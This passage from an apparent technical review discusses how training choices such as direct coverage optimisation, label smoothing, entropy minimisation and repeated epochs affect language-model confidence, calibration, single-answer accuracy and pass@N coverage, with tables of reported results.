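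Chen and colleagues trace the decline to overconfidence. They measured the probability of the greedy answer, which is produced by choosing the most likely token at every step. This probability rose throughout training, but only a small share of the most confident answers were right. When a confident answer was wrong, repeated sampling mostly produced the same mistake.

They also prove that the best confidence falls as the number of attempts, N, grows. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to each problem, and its first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%. For a single attempt, it should always give the first choice. For N attempts, it should give the first and second choices with probabilities in the ratio 1.5^(1/(N−1)) to 1, which puts the first choice at 0.60 for two attempts and 0.51 for ten. With many attempts, the policy with the best coverage is therefore underconfident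 rather than well calibrated.

Easy training problems did the most harm. Chen and colleagues calculated how a training step on unseen problems of each difficulty would affect the test loss for pass@256. Early in the first epoch, problems at every level would lower the loss. Near its end, the second-easiest level would no longer lower it, and the easiest would raise it.

### A loss that fades as confidence grows

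Their remedy, direct coverage optimisation (DCO), minimises the negative log of pass@N for each training problem:

L = −log(1 − (1 − p)^N).

Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

With N = 1, F is always 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With N = 100, F is 0.95 when p is 0.001, 0.58 when p is 0.01 and 0.0003 when p is 0.1. Once the right answer is likely enough to turn up within 100 attempts, the example has almost no effect on training. Chen and colleagues replace examples with a very small F so that each batch still contains enough useful ones.

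F shrinks towards zero but never turns negative, so DCO, like focal loss, is not a capped loss.

After four epochs of training with N = 256, the model was far less confident than after training with cross-entropy. Coverage for a given number of attempts was highest when the N used in training was close to that number.

When a model writes out its reasoning, it can reach the same answer through many chains of thought. Computing p exactly would mean adding the probabilities of all of them, so Chen and colleagues estimated it from samples. The table compares cross-entropy with this approximate form of DCO at N = 64.

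| Measure | Cross-entropy, epoch 3 | Cross-entropy, epoch 5 | DCO, epoch 3 | DCO, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 9.0% | 9.9% | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| pass@16 | 41.6% | 40.9% | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| pass@64 | 61.7% | 60.9% | 63.1% | 64.3% |

DCO lowered single-answer accuracy by two percentage points but raised pass@64 by more than three. The decline under cross-entropy was much smaller than for direct answers and barely larger than the statistical uncertainty. Confidence in the final answer also rose less, which fits the explanation.

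The researchers then applied the idea to formal proofs, where a model proposes one step at a time and a proof checker tests it. They limited the model's confidence in each step to roughly 1/M. A larger M widens the search but makes long proofs harder to find. With M = 8, a particular four-step proof has a probability of about 1 in 4,096, so 4,000 attempts find it about 62% of the time. The same number of attempts finds a particular six-step proof 1.5% of the time.

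On theorems from Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics, the best single value of M raised the success rate from 55.6% to 56.5% with 4,000 attempts per theorem. Pooling the attempts of five models with different values of M, including one trained with cross-entropy, gave 62.2%. One cross-entropy model with the same total number of attempts reached 57.0%. Five separately trained cross-entropy models would have been a better comparison, because pooling separately trained models may help even when they all have the same confidence limit.

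### Calibration after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on examples of requests and good responses. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Lu, Huang and Zeng (2025) found that instruction tuning makes models overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then tuned three open models with and without label smoothing at ε = 0.1. The next table shows the MMLU results after tuning on the Tulu3Mixture dataset.

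| Model | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, smoothing | ECE, no smoothing | ECE, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 34.1 | 2.0 |

Smoothing removed most of the calibration error and hardly changed accuracy. It was less effective on Alpaca, another tuning dataset, where Gemma 2's error fell only from 34.3 to 12.5 points. On a second test, HellaSwag, the published figures for Mistral and Gemma 2 after tuning on Alpaca are identical in every column, probably because of a copying error, so the HellaSwag results need some caution.

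*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to translated versions of such tests. The table gives the paper's averages over the 42 languages of GlobalMMLU, before and after tuning on the OpenHermes dataset.

| Model | Accuracy: base, tuned, tuned with smoothing | ECE: base, tuned, tuned with smoothing |
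|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35.4%, 37.2%, 37.4% | 4.1, 5.3, 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1%, 43.9%, 43.8% | 2.3, 7.1, 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6%, 37.2%, 37.0% | 5.1, 31.7, 4.4 |

Tuning raised confidence even in languages missing from the tuning data. In Yoruba, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same, and smoothing visibly reduced the excess confidence. Tuning a model in English can therefore make it overconfident in languages nobody tested, and smoothing the English labels helps reduce that overconfidence.

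Huang and colleagues write that models generally lose calibration and gain little or no accuracy. Results are more mixed on their second benchmark, which covers 29 languages and offers up to ten answers per question. There, tuning without smoothing reduced Mistral's calibration error from 15.0 to about 13 points, and one of the tuning datasets raised Gemma 2's accuracy from 13.7% to 25.3%.

### Small models with large vocabularies

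Lu and colleagues tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data and found that smoothing helped the smaller models less. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary cannot easily become overconfident.

The argument starts from the last layer, which multiplies a vector of D numbers, the hidden state, by a matrix to produce one logit per token. If each entry of the hidden state is at most σ_h in size, and the matrix stretches a vector by at most a factor σ_C, the logit vector has a length of at most

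R = σ_C σ_h √D.

A vector of limited length allows only a limited gap between the top logit and the rest. With V tokens, the highest possible confidence is approximately

1 / (1 + (V − 1) exp(−R)).

If R is 13, this limit is 0.90 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens but 0.64 for one of 250,000, because the wrong tokens together take more of the probability. Doubling D while keeping the other two factors fixed raises R to 18.4 and the limit for the larger vocabulary to 0.997. With 250,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, label smoothing has a target gap of 14.6. A model whose largest possible gap is 13 can't reach this target, so smoothing never pulls its confidence down, although it still weakens the push upwards.

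This is only a bound, and training can change both σ_C and σ_h. The bound also concerns the whole vocabulary, whereas Huang and colleagues calculated confidence from the candidate answers alone. With four candidates, a gap of 13 would allow a confidence above 0.99999. The size of the vocabulary therefore can't directly explain underconfidence on a test scored this way.

Gemma 2 is an apparent exception, since its 2-billion-parameter version has a vocabulary of 256,000 and was still badly overconfident. It uses logit soft-capping, which replaces each final logit z with 30 tanh(z/30). This keeps every logit between −30 and 30, but two logits can still differ by almost 60, far more than near-certainty requires. Within that range, cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct token's logit moves further above the others, so soft-capping does not limit confidence the way a capped loss does.

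Lu and colleagues go further and suggest that soft-capping lets small models become overconfident by lowering their minimum entropy. But the tanh function only shrinks logits and the gaps between them, so by itself it makes predictions less confident. The overconfidence must come from the weights that Gemma 2 learned, perhaps as an indirect effect of training with soft-capping. Their comparison with the first Gemma model can't isolate the effect of soft-capping, because the two generations also differ in other ways.

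Smoothing also uses a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. Efficient software for ordinary cross-entropy avoids storing every logit, but the smoothed loss also depends on the average logit. Lu and colleagues wrote a program that accumulates this average while it calculates the rest of the loss. For 8,192 tokens in Gemma 2 2B, the program cut peak memory from 28,000 to 1,164 megabytes.

### Evidence for lowering entropy

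Other researchers have improved reasoning by making language models more confident. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) minimise the entropy of a model's predictions without using any correct answers. This is the confidence penalty with its sign reversed and the cross-entropy term removed.

One study tested three ways to lower the entropy of a language model's predictions. The first fine-tunes the model on its own answers to lower the entropy of each token. The second uses reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward. The third adjusts the logits during generation without changing the weights. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the second method matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used 60,000 labelled examples.

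Several groups found similar gains. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* describes a method that lowers semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning rather than wording. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports large improvements from one unlabelled example and about ten training steps. The researchers had trained their own 7-billion-parameter model on text with benchmark questions removed, so it could not simply have memorised the answers.

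Ten training steps on one question can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so the training probably brings out abilities the model already has. Some of the improvement may also be in how the model presents its answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that some of the Qwen mathematics models scored near zero before training because they had trouble following instructions, which inflates their gains. Models that already followed instructions well also improved.

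*Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* (Wang) examines an experiment that raised entropy instead of lowering it. A small Qwen mathematics model, trained with only an entropy term and no reward for correct answers, gained 27.4 percentage points on a set of MATH problems. If raising and lowering entropy can both produce large gains in the same family of models, the change in confidence may not be what causes them.

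The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that entropy minimisation is useful only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and is more confident when it is right. It also cites later work in which continued minimisation led to overconfidence and worse reasoning.

### Single answers and coverage

These results mostly concern the accuracy of single answers, so they need not contradict those of Chen and colleagues. Suppose a model's most likely answer is right on 70% of problems and has a probability of 0.4 on each of them. On the other 30%, the right answer has a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one is more likely. Pass@1 is 31% and pass@100 is almost 100%. If training makes the model always give its most likely answer, both become 70%, so single-answer accuracy more than doubles but extra attempts no longer help.

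Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, shows a similar trade-off. A study led by Yang Yue, reported by The Decoder, found that this training improves success on the first attempt (pass@1) but does not let a model solve problems that the original model could not. The original models did better when given enough attempts. This training also tends to reduce entropy sharply, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that larger reductions went with worse calibration.

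But coverage does not always fall as confidence rises. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on long worked solutions from stronger models. They fixed training at 51,200 steps and varied how often they repeated the same examples. The table shows averages over two mathematics competitions (AIME 2024 and 2025) and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. For Pass@n, models had 16 attempts at each mathematics problem and 4 at each science problem.

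| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Olmo3-7B pass@n | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 40.1% | 8.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 63.8% | 29.1% | 50.3% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 73.7% | 22.9% | 49.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 71.5% | 12.4% | 37.6% |

As Olmo3-7B trained on the same examples more times, its held-out loss rose and the entropy of its predictions fell. Its accuracy and coverage improved until it had memorised the training text, then levelled off. The smaller Qwen3-4B memorised the text sooner and got much worse with further repetition.

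Much of the gain may come from models learning to finish their answers. Models trained for one epoch completed 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, while those trained for 32 epochs completed about 89%. An unfinished solution usually has no final answer to score, so finishing more often would raise both accuracy and coverage. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that worked solutions with wrong final answers were about as useful for training as correct ones, which suggests that the models were learning how to lay out and conclude an argument more than they were learning new mathematics.

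The difference between single-answer accuracy and coverage therefore explains Chen and colleagues' results and the effects of reinforcement learning, but not why some training improves both measures while lowering entropy. Kopiczko and colleagues allowed at most 16 attempts, so coverage over hundreds of attempts might still have declined.

### Fine-tuning past the lowest held-out loss

Held-out loss also rose without a fall in task scores in a study of commercial applications. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 5,000 examples from each of four customer tasks for one, two, four or eight epochs. In every combination of model and task, held-out loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Task scores, which were mostly assigned by another language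 model, held steady or rose through eight epochs.

Held-out loss can be a good guide to the learning rate even when it is a poor guide to the number of epochs. When O'Neill and colleagues varied only the learning rate and the batch size, runs with a lower loss usually had higher task scores. The rank correlation was between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score.

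Longer training made a Qwen model tuned for customer support worse at following general instructions, which the task scores did not show. Its score on IFEval, a test of this ability, fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. The judge was also biased, because the researchers had selected the training examples by the same standard it applied. O'Neill and colleagues recommend stopping after about two epochs, mainly to preserve the ability to follow instructions.

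They also found that new examples lowered held-out loss more than repeated ones did. Kopiczko and colleagues' result seems to be the reverse, but they judged repetition by problem-solving accuracy, and their held-out loss also rose with repetition.

Neither study tested a loss that limits confidence, and O'Neill and colleagues did not measure calibration. Overconfidence is a likely reason for the rising loss, but a fine-tuned model may also have learned a style of answer that differs from the held-out text. It would then give that text a low probability even when its own answers were good.

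Training for more epochs can also improve accuracy on familiar data while reducing it on other data. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about DNA. On data like its training examples, its accuracy rose from about 68% after one epoch to 90% after 16. On a different kind of data, accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four epochs and fell to 68% by epoch 32.
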